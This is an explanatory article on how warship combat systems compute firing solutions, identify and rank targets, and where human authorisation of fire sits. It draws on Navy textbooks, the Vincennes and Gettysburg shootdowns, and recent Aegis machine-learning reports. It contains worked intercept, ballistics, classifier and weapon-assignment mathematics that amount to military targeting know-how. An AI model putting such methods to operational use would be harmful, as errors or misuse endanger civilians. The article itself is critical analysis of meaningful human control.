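# Human Authorisation of Weapons Fire on Warships with Computed Firing Solutions

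## What a firing solution is and who acts on it

A firing solution is the computed aim, timing and weapon settings that should make a weapon hit a moving target. A ship needs one because the target moves while the shell or missile is in flight. On a modern warship, computers calculate the solution and do much of the work that comes before it, including combining radar returns, tracking each object near the ship, helping to identify it and matching it with a weapon. In many modes, the weapon does not fire until a crew member gives a firing authorisation, the human act that permits a particular engagement. This may be a spoken order, the turn of a key or the press of a button.

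*Introduction*, the first chapter of a US Navy weapons textbook, states, "At the functional center of every weapon system is a human being." That is easy to accept for a sailor who aims a gun by eye. It is harder to assess for an officer deep inside the ship who sees the target only as a symbol on a screen, did none of the calculation and may have less than a minute to decide. The question is what that officer adds by acting last.

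### One engagement, from detection to assessment

The same textbook chapter describes a complete imaginary engagement. The Navy's manual for weapon technicians reprints the description as *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, changing little except the names. In the example, a guided-missile cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off a hostile country's coast at two in the morning. Its battle group is on alert because hostilities are probable. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat when the captain is absent, is on watch.

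First, a passive receiver detects a radar transmission from the direction of the coast. The receiver's computer compares the signal with a stored library of radar types and puts a symbol on a display along the line of bearing. An officer tells the captain, and data links carry the report to the other ships. The crew know only the direction until, moments later, the long-range search radar picks up a faint return that gives the range.

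The combat system, meaning the ship's linked sensors, computers and weapons, keeps a track for each object it detects. A track is a running record with a number and the object's position, course, speed and identity label. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, calls it the system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object". Each track should correspond to one physical object, but the software that sorts radar measurements into tracks can fail when objects fly close together or move unpredictably (Bath, 2020). Sailors therefore supervise the process. According to *Division Officer Training*, a Navy course for junior officers, a tracking supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of the contact information in the system.

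Identification draws on several clues. In the textbook story, the receiver matches the transmission to a type of attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. A crew can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A reply helps to identify the aircraft, but the air warfare sheet in *Division Officer Training* warns that an aircraft that does not reply may be neutral, hostile or friendly with a broken transponder. In the story, the approaching aircraft's radar then stops searching and locks on to a single target, which usually precedes a missile launch. The receiver registers the change, but the officer decides what it means and concludes that it shows hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a crew may use force.

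When several attackers approach at once, software ranks the tracks by danger and pairs them with weapons, a process called threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Bath lists the factors in the pairing, including which weapons could stop the threat, how many of each remain and how well each would probably perform. The officer in the story simply picks a surface-to-air missile. Practice on current ships seems to vary. Watermolen (2025) writes in *The shield of the fleet* that operators of Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, select the weapon while the computer calculates timing and intercept points. Rich Calabrese, a director at the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, described a larger role for the software in an interview for The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, saying that Aegis itself can assess whether to fire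 a long-range missile early or wait for a closer shot.

Most weapons need a better track than surveillance provides, so the system spends more radar time on the target aircraft. As the aircraft comes within reach, the system uses its course and speed to compute a predicted intercept point, where the missile and aircraft should meet. The officer hears that the system has a solution and has locked on, and acts on both reports without repeating the calculations behind them.

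The officer authorises fire by ordering "batteries released", and the combat system takes over again. According to Bath, it gives the missile a shared clock and coordinate frame while it is still in the launcher, then ignites the motor. Some missiles then home on the target by themselves, while others receive updated target data or steering commands from the ship. In the story, the missile flies at more than twice the speed of sound, and a proximity fuse sets off the warhead beside the aircraft.

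The last step is assessment. The crew conclude that they have destroyed the target when the radar shows it falling and the receiver goes quiet. If they are confident, they need not fire again, which saves ammunition.

### The people in the room

All of this happens in the combat information centre, the compartment where a warship's crew monitor sensor data and direct its weapons. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors work there at any time, in dim light, under a tactical action officer. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that everyone wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

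The commanding officer holds the authority to fire and can delegate it. According to *Division Officer Training*, the commanding officer designates each tactical action officer in writing and usually grants that officer weapons release authority. In *This is the TAO…*, Okerman (2019) found that officers on the aircraft carrier USS John C. Stennis typically needed six to twelve months to advance from the first qualifying watch position to tactical action officer. A six-week course on the ship's defensive systems gave them a common foundation.

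Below the tactical action officer, an air warfare coordinator manages the aircraft and missile tracks and recommends what to do about them. A ship's weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the missile and gun teams by voice or electronically. The console operators are last in this chain. Many are Fire Controlmen, enlisted specialists whom the U.S. Navy (2023) expects to understand the fire control problem and to recommend how to employ weapons. Another group, the Operations Specialists, keeps the displays (U.S. Navy, 2026).

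"The person who acts last" can mean either the officer who authorises the engagement or the operator who works the control. The operator may be carrying out an order from someone with a wider view. An operator needs grounds to refuse, but most of the information that could provide them is on other people's screens.

The officer's view is also second-hand. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air*, reconstructed how the cruiser USS Vincennes came to shoot down an airliner that July. An identification supervisor and an information coordinator passed reports to the air warfare team, and a senior air warfare officer beside the captain turned them into spoken advice. That adviser did not usually read the track data on his own console, since he considered the operators better trained to read it. The captain kept his own display on a simultaneous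 fight with small boats and relied on what the adviser told him about the aircraft. General George Crist, who endorsed the findings, counted seven minutes and five seconds from first detection to the decision to fire, though the captain himself had less than a minute to decide.

Equipment further limits what captains and tactical action officers can see. They rely on large screens driven by the Aegis Display System. *Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reported that tests in fiscal year 2024 still raised concerns about the display system's hardware reliability and software stability, and about the older SPY-1 radar.

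### Three decisions behind one button

A press of the button looks like a single decision. It settles three.

Whether the crew may attack this object depends on what it is and what the rules of engagement allow. Bath distinguishes threats, which the ship should engage, from commercial airliners and debris, which it should not. Evidence of an object's identity is often poor. An officer on active duty complained to Ziezulewicz that drones "just act like airplanes", and airplanes can be good or bad. A former destroyer captain described the remedy as "hook and look", in which the officer selects an unknown track, works to identify it, then checks again in case the system has swapped it with a neighbouring one. The captain said this is hard with a couple of aircraft in the sky and very hard with fifteen aircraft as well as missiles and drones.

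Whether to attack now is a separate matter. Waiting brings better information and uses up chances to shoot. Bath gives a simplified formula that puts a size on the cost. Suppose a ship has *L* successive layers of defence, each with probability *p* of stopping any one attacker, and *T* attackers are coming. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping them all is

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*]^*T*

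With five attackers and *p* = 0.7, one layer stops the whole raid about 17 per cent of the time, two layers about 62 per cent and three layers about 87 per cent. A crew who use the first layer's time for checking reduce their chance of stopping the whole raid from 87 to 62 per cent. Real layers share radars and tracks, so treating them as independent is optimistic. More importantly, the formula omits the chance that one of the five is an airliner, and somebody has to weigh that against the lost layer.

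The remaining decision is how to hit the object, which is the decision computers handle best. A good firing solution has no bearing on whether the target is lawful. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed an American F/A-18 that the ship's crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. The weapon went exactly where the firing solution directed it. A lock-on report means that the missile can reach the track, but an officer under pressure can easily take it as confirmation that the track was identified correctly.

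### In the loop, on the loop, fully autonomous

Three terms describe how much a weapon depends on a person to fire. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a person stops it. Once someone has activated a fully autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets with no further human action, which some writers call "human out of the loop".

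The US military's definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how advanced the technology is. A simple device can therefore be fully autonomous even if a very sophisticated one waits for a person's decision every time. There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that the term "autonomous weapons" is still disputed as the Pentagon adds AI to its arsenal.

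The directive's in-the-loop category, which it labels "semi-autonomous", covers weapons that engage only targets "selected by a human operator". A missile that homes by itself after launch still qualifies, because a person chose its target. On a warship, though, selecting a target can involve very different amounts of work. An officer is in the loop after studying a track for ten minutes and deciding that it is hostile, but also after accepting the top entry on a list of objects that software has already found, labelled and ranked.

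The category can also change on the same ship from one hour to the next. Calabrese told The War Zone that Aegis "theoretically could operate fully autonomously", and that how far it does so depends on how much the crew trust it. He used "in the loop" loosely, saying that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop" and then describing operators as in the loop in the sense that they know what is happening and can cancel it. Under the directive, that is supervision, or being on the loop. Calabrese called it "command by negation", a naval phrase that Crist had used of the captain of the Vincennes, whose subordinates ran the air picture for him. Using the phrase for software puts the machine in the role of a trusted subordinate. Lockheed Martin sells the automation, and Calabrese was talking about the fastest threats. The aircraft in the textbook took several minutes to arrive,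 long enough for a person to approve the shot. It is a separate question whether approving a shot, or being able to stop it, amounts to meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have real, informed influence over each use of force.

### Two kinds of AI, and ordinary mathematics

"AI" on a warship covers two kinds of software. The older kind follows rules that people wrote. Aegis crews enter doctrine statements, which set in advance what the combat system does with tracks that meet given conditions. The Navy training manual chapter *Fire Control Systems* describes these statements as how operators control the system's main programs, and describes Aegis as the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Aegis entered service in 1983, so warships were able to fire without a person's approval decades before the current wave of AI.

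The newer kind is machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to many examples instead of writing out its rules. Watermolen reports that the Navy now uses it to speed up radar processing and to filter out environmental noise, which helps most against small drones. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, looked for uses at every step from finding a target to assessing the result.

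Doctrine statements and learned filters fail differently for the person at the control. A crew can read a doctrine statement, argue about it and switch it off, and when it goes wrong an investigator can find the line responsible, but a learned filter has no such line. The filter also runs before a track exists, so if it discards a real missile as noise, no symbol appears and no one can decide whether to fire. Human operators can make the same mistake. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that crews who drop clutter too routinely "could end up dropping a missile".

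Once the system has a good track, it finds the intercept point mostly by predicting where the target will be and solving for the moment when the weapon can meet it. The mathematics is much older than the computers that now do it.

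## How the ship computes where to aim

To hit a moving ship, a gun must point ahead of it, to where it will be when the shell lands. "The fire control problem" is naval officers' term for finding that place and getting a weapon there. *Ballistics and the Fire Control Problem*, a naval textbook chapter that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online, divides the problem into the target's movement during the weapon's flight and the forces that bend the weapon's path.

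### The intercept condition

Radar or optical instruments measure the target's distance and direction, and repeated measurements give its speed and direction of travel. In the textbook's method, the target's predicted position is its present position plus its velocity multiplied by the weapon's flight time.

The weapon has to reach that position at the same moment as the target, which gives the condition

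|*r* + *vt*| = *st*

Here *r* is the target's position at the moment of firing, measured from the ship, and *v* is the target's velocity relative to the ship. Both have a direction as well as a size. The flight time *t* is the only unknown, and *s* is the weapon's average speed over the flight. The left side is the target's distance from the ship after *t* seconds, and the right side is how far the weapon travels in that time.

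Suppose a target 8,000 m away is crossing at right angles to the line of sight at 15 m/s, or about 29 knots. The firing ship is stationary and its shell averages 500 m/s. By Pythagoras' theorem,

8,000² + (15*t*)² = (500*t*)²

and *t* comes to about 16.0 seconds. The target covers about 240 m in that time. This distance is the lead, and from the gun it spans an angle of about 1.7 degrees. A gunner who ignored it would miss by more than the length of a destroyer.

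When the weapon is faster than the target, the condition has exactly one positive solution. When the weapon is slower, there may be no positive solution, as when a submarine fires a torpedo at a faster ship that is running away.

### Gravity, air and a rolling deck

In practice *s* is not known in advance. Air slows the shell throughout its flight, so its average speed depends on how far it goes. Calculating the future position therefore requires the flight time, which itself depends on the future position.

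According to FAS, the computer finds the flight time by repeated estimation. It first calculates the flight time to the target's present position. It then works out where the target will be after that time, calculates the flight time to the new point, and repeats the process until two successive times differ by very little, say a hundred-thousandth of a second. In the example, the first pass gives 16.0000 seconds, the second gives 16.0072, and the third agrees with the second to within that tolerance. A fast aircraft would require more passes.

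Each pass also has to allow for the shell's curved path. Over 16 seconds, gravity alone would pull a shell about 1,250 m below the line of the barrel, so the barrel must point roughly 9 degrees above the target. Drag is harder to calculate because it depends on the shell's speed, which drag keeps changing, and no simple equation gives the path. *Exterior Ballistics*, from the US Navy's mechanical-computer-era textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, explains how the Navy dealt with this. Proving-ground staff fired four to seven shots at each of several elevations, then used the results to compute a range table, which lists the elevation and flight time for every 100 yards of range.

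A range table is calculated for no wind, standard air, a stationary gun and target, and an earth that does not rotate. Gunners correct for each departure from these conditions, and for barrel wear. The table for the Navy's 5-inch gun uses a muzzle speed of 2,500 feet per second, the average over a barrel's life, although a new barrel reaches 2,600. The shell's spin also carries it to the right. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Surface Fire Control Problem* gives this drift as 10 yards at a range of 5,000 yards and 69 yards at 10,000.

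The calculation also includes the firing ship's own movement, which at 30 knots is almost 17 yards a second. The textbook method splits the motion of both ships into a part along the line of sight, which changes the range, and a part across it, which changes the bearing. If two ships steam straight at each other at 30 knots each, the range closes at 60 knots.

When the ship rolls and the deck tilts across the line of sight, a raised barrel swings to one side and points lower. Turning the gun back by the same angle does not correct this, because the gun turns in the plane of the tilted deck. A gyroscope measures the tilt, and the computer works out a combined correction. It then issues the gun orders, which give the angle to turn the gun from the ship's bow and the angle to raise it. Some error always remains, so the crew watch where the shells fall and adjust the aim, which is called spotting.

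### What a turn does to the solution

The calculation depends on the target keeping its course and speed. *FM4 110*, a US Army manual on anti-aircraft gunnery, stated explicitly that the target is assumed to fly in a straight line at constant speed while the crew determine and apply the data, while they fire, and during the shell's flight. The target can therefore invalidate the solution by changing course or speed before the gun fires as well as while the shell is in flight.

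If the target in the example starts turning at 1.5 degrees per second when the gun fires, without losing speed, then after 16 seconds it is heading 24 degrees off its old course and is about 50 m to one side of the predicted point. A destroyer is roughly 20 m wide, so the shell misses even though the computer's calculation was correct.

This error grows with the square of the flight time. If the shell needed only 8 seconds, the same turn would shift the target by about 13 m, and the shell might well hit. Aircraft are much harder to hit, because a pilot who turns at twice the acceleration of gravity is about 250 m from the predicted point after five seconds.

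Rangekeepers, the mechanical computers that aimed naval guns for much of the twentieth century, predicted a target's range from an earlier observation. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Introduction to Fire Control* explains the method. The crew entered an observed range. The machine used the courses and speeds of the two ships to calculate how fast the range was changing, multiplied that rate by the time on a built-in clock, and added the result to the observed range. Fresh observations could correct the rate, but each prediction assumed that the latest rate would stay constant, a weakness the designers accepted.

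FAS defends the assumption of a straight course on tactical grounds. A straight course is the shortest way through danger, and an attacker who swerves hard enough to avoid being hit will probably miss as well. This argument is reasonable for attackers, but the point about missing doesn't apply to a ship that is only trying to get away, because it isn't aiming at anything.

Captains under fire learned to steer for the splashes of the last salvo. Naval Gazing (2020) explains that a rangekeeper ran continuously and kept moving its aim point, so the one place the enemy would not be aiming was where its last salvo had landed. The best-known case is the battle off Samar in the Philippines on 25 October 1944, when Japanese battleships and cruisers surprised a group of small American escort carriers.

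The captain of one of them, USS Gambier Bay, recorded his account less than two months later in *The Battle* (Viewig, 1944). By his account, cruisers some 15,000 yards away were firing four-gun salvos every minute or minute and a half. He watched the splashes approach his ship and judged when the next salvo would hit. Then he turned towards the side they were coming from, and the salvo landed where the ship would have been. He kept this up for half an hour. When the cruisers were about 10,000 yards away, a shell burst beside the hull and flooded an engine room. The ship slowed from 19.5 knots to about 11, after which almost every salvo did damage, and she sank.

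Viewig could see only the splashes, so we can't tell from his account whether the Japanese computer was in error or the men correcting it were predictable. He described their spotting as "rather methodical", which made the next salvo easy to anticipate. Slow firing also helped, since at full speed his ship moved 600 to 900 m between salvos. The end of his account fits the arithmetic, because as the range closed, the shells spent less time in the air and a turn moved his ship less far before they landed.

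The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, tried to improve prediction for anti-aircraft guns. His early designs could follow a straight course very closely, but they overshot enormously when the aircraft changed course. A predictor that responds quickly to turns also responds to small tracking errors, and smoothing out those errors delays its response to turns. Wiener used statistics from recorded flights to optimise this trade-off. His method did not substantially improve on existing practice when it used 10 seconds of past data to predict 20 seconds ahead. He was mostly concerned with aircraft on roughly straight and level courses, so this result does not show how well the method would have handled violent turns.

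The officials who circulated the report wrote in its foreword that if engineers ever made guns deadly enough against aircraft that flew straight, enemy pilots would have to stop flying straight. A later study by The Analytic Sciences Corporation addressed this problem for ships' guns by comparing adaptive tracking filters, programs that change how they weigh new measurements when a target begins to manoeuvre. Choosing among them meant trading accuracy against complexity. A better filter detects a turn sooner, but it cannot predict a turn that the pilot has not yet decided to make.

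### The jobs that people lost

Before rangekeepers, people did the prediction. Officers could work out a gun's angles on paper, but too slowly for the answer to be useful. Early in the twentieth century they began to plot range against time on a moving chart and read the rate of change from the slope of the line. The plotter mentally extended the line to allow for the delay before the guns fired. The rangekeeper took over both the arithmetic and the extrapolation, though at first crews still kept a plot to check the rate it produced.

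Gun crews once worked out their own sight settings. Later, the director, a sighting station high in the ship, measured the target's position for all of them, and the computer sent gun orders to dials at each mount. One sailor, the pointer, raised or lowered the barrel until his indicator matched the dial, and another, the trainer, did the same for direction. This method, called "pointer following", could be accurate, but tired crews made mistakes in long battles. Power drives, which spread during the Second World War, let the guns follow the computer's orders directly, so sailors no longer had to match the dials by hand.

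Sailors still stood around the mechanical computer in a compartment below deck, monitoring it and entering values such as the expected muzzle speed. In the 1970s the US Navy began to replace these machines with digital computers, which solved the same equations in software and took more of their data straight from the ship's sensors. This removed much of the sailors' work of setting and tending the machine. The change was slow, and battleships still used mechanical rangekeepers in the 1991 Gulf War.

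Some of these losses removed more human judgement than others. A sailor matching two pointers could not tell whether the ordered angle was right, so replacing him with a motor removed little judgement. A plotter could see when a range did not fit the plotted line. The director's crew could also check the solution, because the computer used it to keep their sights on the target. If the sights drifted off, the estimated course or speed was wrong, and on some systems the operators could feed back a correction. A modern operator who receives a finished solution depends on the checks the designers chose to display.

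Naval Ordnance and Gunnery warned students that the mechanical computers "can not think" and that a solution could be no more accurate than the information the crew put in.

### Shells and guided missiles

A gun crew can't correct the path of an ordinary shell after firing it, though they can adjust the next shot. FAS's *Guidance and Control*, another chapter of the naval textbook, explains that a guided missile's control system repeatedly detects the error in its path and moves the control surfaces to reduce it. Navies needed such weapons because targets had become better at evading, according to FAS course notes. A few guns fire guided projectiles, which work on the same principle as guided missiles.

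A missile still needs a firing solution at launch, but a rougher one will do. The first phase, the boost, only has to put the missile where it can detect the target or receive signals from the ship. During the midcourse phase, often the longest, commands or target data can bring it close to the target. In the terminal phase it makes its final corrections, with less time for each. The Standard SM-2 uses all three phases, but the older SM-1 and the Sea Sparrow have no midcourse guidance.

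Missiles differ in how they get their steering corrections. In command guidance, the ship tracks both missile and target, computes the missile's path and sends it steering orders. In semi-active homing, the missile steers by the reflection of the ship's radar off the target, so the ship must keep its radar on the target. An active missile carries its own small, short-range radar. A passive missile follows heat, radio signals or other energy that the target gives off.

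In the earlier example, the ship turned as the gun fired, and a shell aimed at the original intercept point missed by 50 m. If a guided missile with the same flight time received a perfect update two seconds before arrival, the turn could move the ship less than a metre from its predicted position in those two seconds. The missile must be agile enough to use the update, and FAS notes that the demands on the missile rise with the target's acceleration. A guided missile can also fail in ways that a shell cannot. A semi-active missile may lose the reflection, and a decoy may draw a passive one away.

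Guidance therefore denies any aircraft or ship that the crew have chosen to engage much of the protection that Gambier Bay gained by turning. The intercept condition contains only position, velocity, flight time and weapon speed, so an airliner and a bomber on the same path at the same speed have the same solution.

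## How software identifies and ranks targets before anyone is asked to fire

The firing solution does not distinguish an airliner from a bomber, so the crew depend on the earlier steps of tracking, identification, threat ranking and weapon pairing, and errors in any of these steps carry through to the recommendation to fire.

### Merging reports into one track

A ship's sensors give different information about the same aircraft. A search radar gives its range and bearing, but a radar receiver gives only its bearing. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, points out that each sensor also has its own refresh rate and ways of failing. Before software can combine two reports, it has to determine whether they come from the same object.

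The usual textbook test for whether two reports describe the same aircraft compares the gap between them with the sensors' typical errors. Suppose one radar, with a typical error of 100 m, puts an aircraft at a range of 10,000 m. A better radar, with a typical error of 50 m, puts an aircraft on the same bearing at 10,200 m. The combined error is about 112 m (the square root of 100² + 50²). The gap of 200 m is less than twice that, and designers commonly accept a gap of up to three times the combined error. The software therefore treats the reports as one aircraft. It averages them, giving the better radar four times the weight, and puts the track at 10,160 m with a typical error of about 45 m.

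If there is only one aircraft, the merged track is more accurate than either report. If there are two, flying 200 m apart, one of them now has no track. The stated error still shrinks to 45 m, because its formula assumes that the match was right. The merged track may also combine one aircraft's IFF reply with the other's speed. The opposite mistake gives one aircraft two tracks, and the crew may then fire missiles at the duplicate.

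In a request for new software quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the Pentagon wrote that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". The request concerns missile and space defence, but ships face the same difficulty, and sharing tracks adds another. The Cooperative Engagement Capability, a US Navy network, lets one ship use another's radar measurements. According to DOT&E, tracking exercises by the cruiser USS Chosin in 2025, some with a destroyer on this network, revealed performance issues in both Aegis and the network. The public report does not describe the issues, so it is unclear whether they involved mismatched tracks.

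### Attaching an identity

Each track needs a label such as friend, neutral, hostile or unknown. An IFF reply is useful evidence, but anyone with the right transponder can send a civilian code. Software and operators therefore compare the code with how the aircraft flies, because a disguised attacker can copy a code much more easily than an airliner's size and speed. In Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025), Ben FitzGerald, chief executive of the software company Rebellion Defense, gave two examples of objects that deserve a closer look: one that identifies itself as an airliner but is smaller than a passenger jet and very slow, and an "oil tanker" moving faster than any tanker ever has.

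Radar emissions can indicate an aircraft's type, but when two aircraft lie in the same direction, the software or an operator may attribute the transmission to the wrong one. Published air routes and schedules also help identify airliners, which mostly keep to them. But airliners sometimes leave late or detour around storms, and an attacker can fly along a civilian route. In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though it was on such a route.

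None of these clues is conclusive, and their weight depends on how many hostile aircraft there are to begin with.

### How often a "hostile" label is right

Suppose 1 track in 1,000 near a ship is hostile, and a classifier, a program that assigns labels, is right 99 per cent of the time on hostile and harmless tracks alike. Among 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier labels 99 of those "hostile". It also mislabels 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless tracks, which is 999. Of the 1,098 tracks labelled "hostile", 99 are hostile, or about 9 per cent.

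A track that the classifier labels hostile has only about a 9 per cent chance of being hostile, even though the classifier is "99 per cent accurate". Harmless tracks are so common that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than there are attackers. An officer who knows the accuracy figure could easily mistake it for the chance that the track is hostile, and so overstate that chance elevenfold. A "harmless" label is wrong only about once in 99,000 times, but each such error is an attacker the crew may ignore.

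Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999. Each new clue multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often hostile tracks produce that clue divided by how often harmless tracks do. The classifier's "hostile" label has a ratio of 99 per cent to 1 per cent, or 99, so the odds become 99 to 999, which is the same 9 per cent probability. The table shows the effect of one more clue, using invented but plausible rates.

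| Further evidence | Hostile tracks that show it | Harmless tracks that show it | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9% |
| Civilian IFF reply | 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| No IFF reply | 90% | 30% | 23% |
| "Hostile" label from a second, independent classifier | 99% | 1% | 91% |
| Fire-control radar locked on to the ship | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |

Silence on IFF is only modest evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since many harmless drones and small aircraft carry no transponder. A radar lock is strong evidence if somebody has matched it to the right track. A second classifier helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If both programs use the same radar data, they will tend to misclassify the same aircraft, so their agreement adds little.

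The share of tracks that are hostile matters as much as the clues do. In a raid where 1 track in 10 is hostile, the same label from the same classifier would be right 92 per cent of the time. Intelligence about an expected attack should therefore change how a crew reads a label, but if the intelligence is wrong, every label that depends on it becomes less trustworthy. Engineers can also tune the classifier to demand stronger evidence. Outside such a raid, if they cut its false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and it still caught 99 per cent of attackers, half of its "hostile" labels would be correct. In practice, a stricter classifier usually misses more attackers.

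### Scoring the danger

Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, reviewed how software ranks threats. They dealt mainly with air defence on land, but much of the method carries over to ships. The ranking they describe starts with aircraft that another system has already classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown. An airliner labelled "unknown" can therefore enter the list of threats even though nobody has judged it to be one.

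The software then assesses capability and intent. Capability is the harm an aircraft could do, judged from its weapons, its distance and the size of its formation. The software must infer intent from the aircraft's speed, heading and height, any fire-control radar it switches on, and attempts to avoid detection. Roux and van Vuuren consider capability fairly straightforward to assess, but intent often very subjective. The evidence for intent may be spread over a wide area and a long time, it comes in forms that designers cannot list in advance, and there is no good model of what another person intends.

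The software scores behaviour that usually goes with hostile intent. This works badly when harmless aircraft behave in the same way. An airliner 40 km away, flying at 250 m/s on a route that crosses the ship's position, will be overhead in 160 seconds. A score based on distance, speed and heading ranks it equally with an attack aircraft flying the same course at the same distance and speed. Height and emissions may separate the two if the designers gave those factors enough weight. Outsiders usually cannot check the weighting because, as Roux and van Vuuren note, developers keep the inner workings of these systems secret.

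Some researchers have tried to make the ranking show how much information the software lacks. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research report, examined a network of linked evidence for ranking threats to ships. Such methods can leave some belief unassigned, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. The researchers wanted operators to consider the software's ranking alongside their own. The software still needed more work, including a graphical interface.

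### Pairing threats with weapons

Krause (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, traces the mathematical version of weapon assignment to early work that set out to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive. The quantity to minimise is

Σ*ᵢ* *Vᵢ* × Π*ⱼ* (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)

Here *Vᵢ* is the value that someone has placed on stopping threat *i*, and *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that weapon *j* destroys it. The product over the weapons assigned to that threat is the probability that the threat survives all of them. Each weapon can go to only one threat.

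Suppose a ship faces two threats worth 10 and 6. Weapon 1 would destroy them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and weapon 2 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. If the ship uses both weapons, there are four possible plans.

| Plan | Calculation | Surviving value |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at threat 10, weapon 2 at threat 6 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Weapon 2 at threat 10, weapon 1 at threat 6 | 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 | 6.8 |
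| Both weapons at threat 10 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 6 | 7.0 |
| Both weapons at threat 6 | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 10.72 |

The best plan leaves a total of 4.4, compared with the full 16 for holding fire. In this basic version a shot can only lower the total, so holding fire never ranks best unless the designers add a penalty for firing.

A simpler method assigns the best remaining weapon to each threat in order of priority. It finds the same plan here, but it can miss a better one. Suppose weapon 2 had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.2 instead. The simple method would still send weapon 1 to the more valuable threat, leaving 6.8, whereas swapping the weapons would leave only 4.3. Software that compares whole plans avoids this mistake but has far more to compute. Two weapons and two threats allow four plans, while ten of each allow ten billion. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method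 solves every large case quickly, so for a big raid a system may have to use a good plan without proving it is the best. Krause also describes dynamic versions, which revise the pairings from one round of an engagement to the next, so an officer may be asked to approve a plan that the software is about to replace.

If the track worth 6 is really an airliner, the calculation still gives 4.4 and still ranks the first plan best, although that plan has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the airliner. The arithmetic is correct, but the value of 6, assigned before the optimisation began, already reflected a judgement that the object ought to be destroyed.

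Changing the 6 to 0 only partly fixes the problem. The best plan would then send both weapons at the real threat, but if the ship had a third weapon, the formula would attach no penalty to firing it at the airliner. The system needs an explicit penalty for a wrongful kill. Suppose the designers set that penalty at 100 on the same scale, and the chance that the second track is an airliner is *q*. Firing weapon 2 at it gives an expected loss of 2 + 2.4(1 − *q*) + 60*q*. Sending both weapons at the other threat gives 1 + 6(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is about 4 per cent, so if the chance of an airliner is any higher, it is better not to fire at the second track. If the penalty is 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.4 per cent.

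No experiment can establish whether the right figure is 100 or 1,000. Somebody has to choose it or leave it out, probably long before the engagement. The identity label matters just as much. In the earlier example, a track labelled "hostile" still had a 91 per cent chance of being harmless, far above either limit.

### What navies use and what they are still testing

Roux and van Vuuren found that by about 2000, most systems that combined threat ranking with weapon assignment were on naval craft, and that crews often ran them fully automatically against missiles launched from a distance. Navies adopted machine learning more cautiously. The first AI system that the US Navy deployed on a warship as an established programme was for predicting maintenance needs on the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, according to The War Zone's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence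 System*.

The largest claim for machine learning in service concerns the Aegis combat system. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) describes software in Aegis that helps separate real threats from other tracks and identify the best defensive weapon. The company analyses mission data ashore and sends ships new files of "weights", the numbers that determine how a learned program behaves. It says an update takes hours or days instead of months, and it wants to move the processing on board. It gives no figures for how often the software labels a track correctly.

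Independent test findings do not fill that gap. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 does not discuss machine learning. DOT&E judged one Aegis variant "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability, and had too little data to judge the effectiveness of several others. One of those is Baseline 10, the version for ships with the newer SPY-6 radar. A flight test in March 2024 was meant to supply data on it, but DOT&E reported that problems with the radar and the weapon system prevented testers from collecting much of that data. Operational testing of Baseline 10 will run until fiscal year 2028. Fabey reports in *As upgraded DDG conducts combat against Iran, Pentagon calls for more testing* that USS Pinckney, the first destroyer in a modernisation programme that includes this radar, has already fought in operations against Iran. The published video showed it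 launching a land-attack missile, which does not test how well its software sorts aircraft.

The US Navy has ordered software from Applied Intuition that uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). It will warn the bridge about ships on dangerous courses and show their classifications and predicted movements in the combat information centre. The software is mainly for navigation and awareness, but its classifications could still influence an officer deciding whether an approaching boat is a threat.

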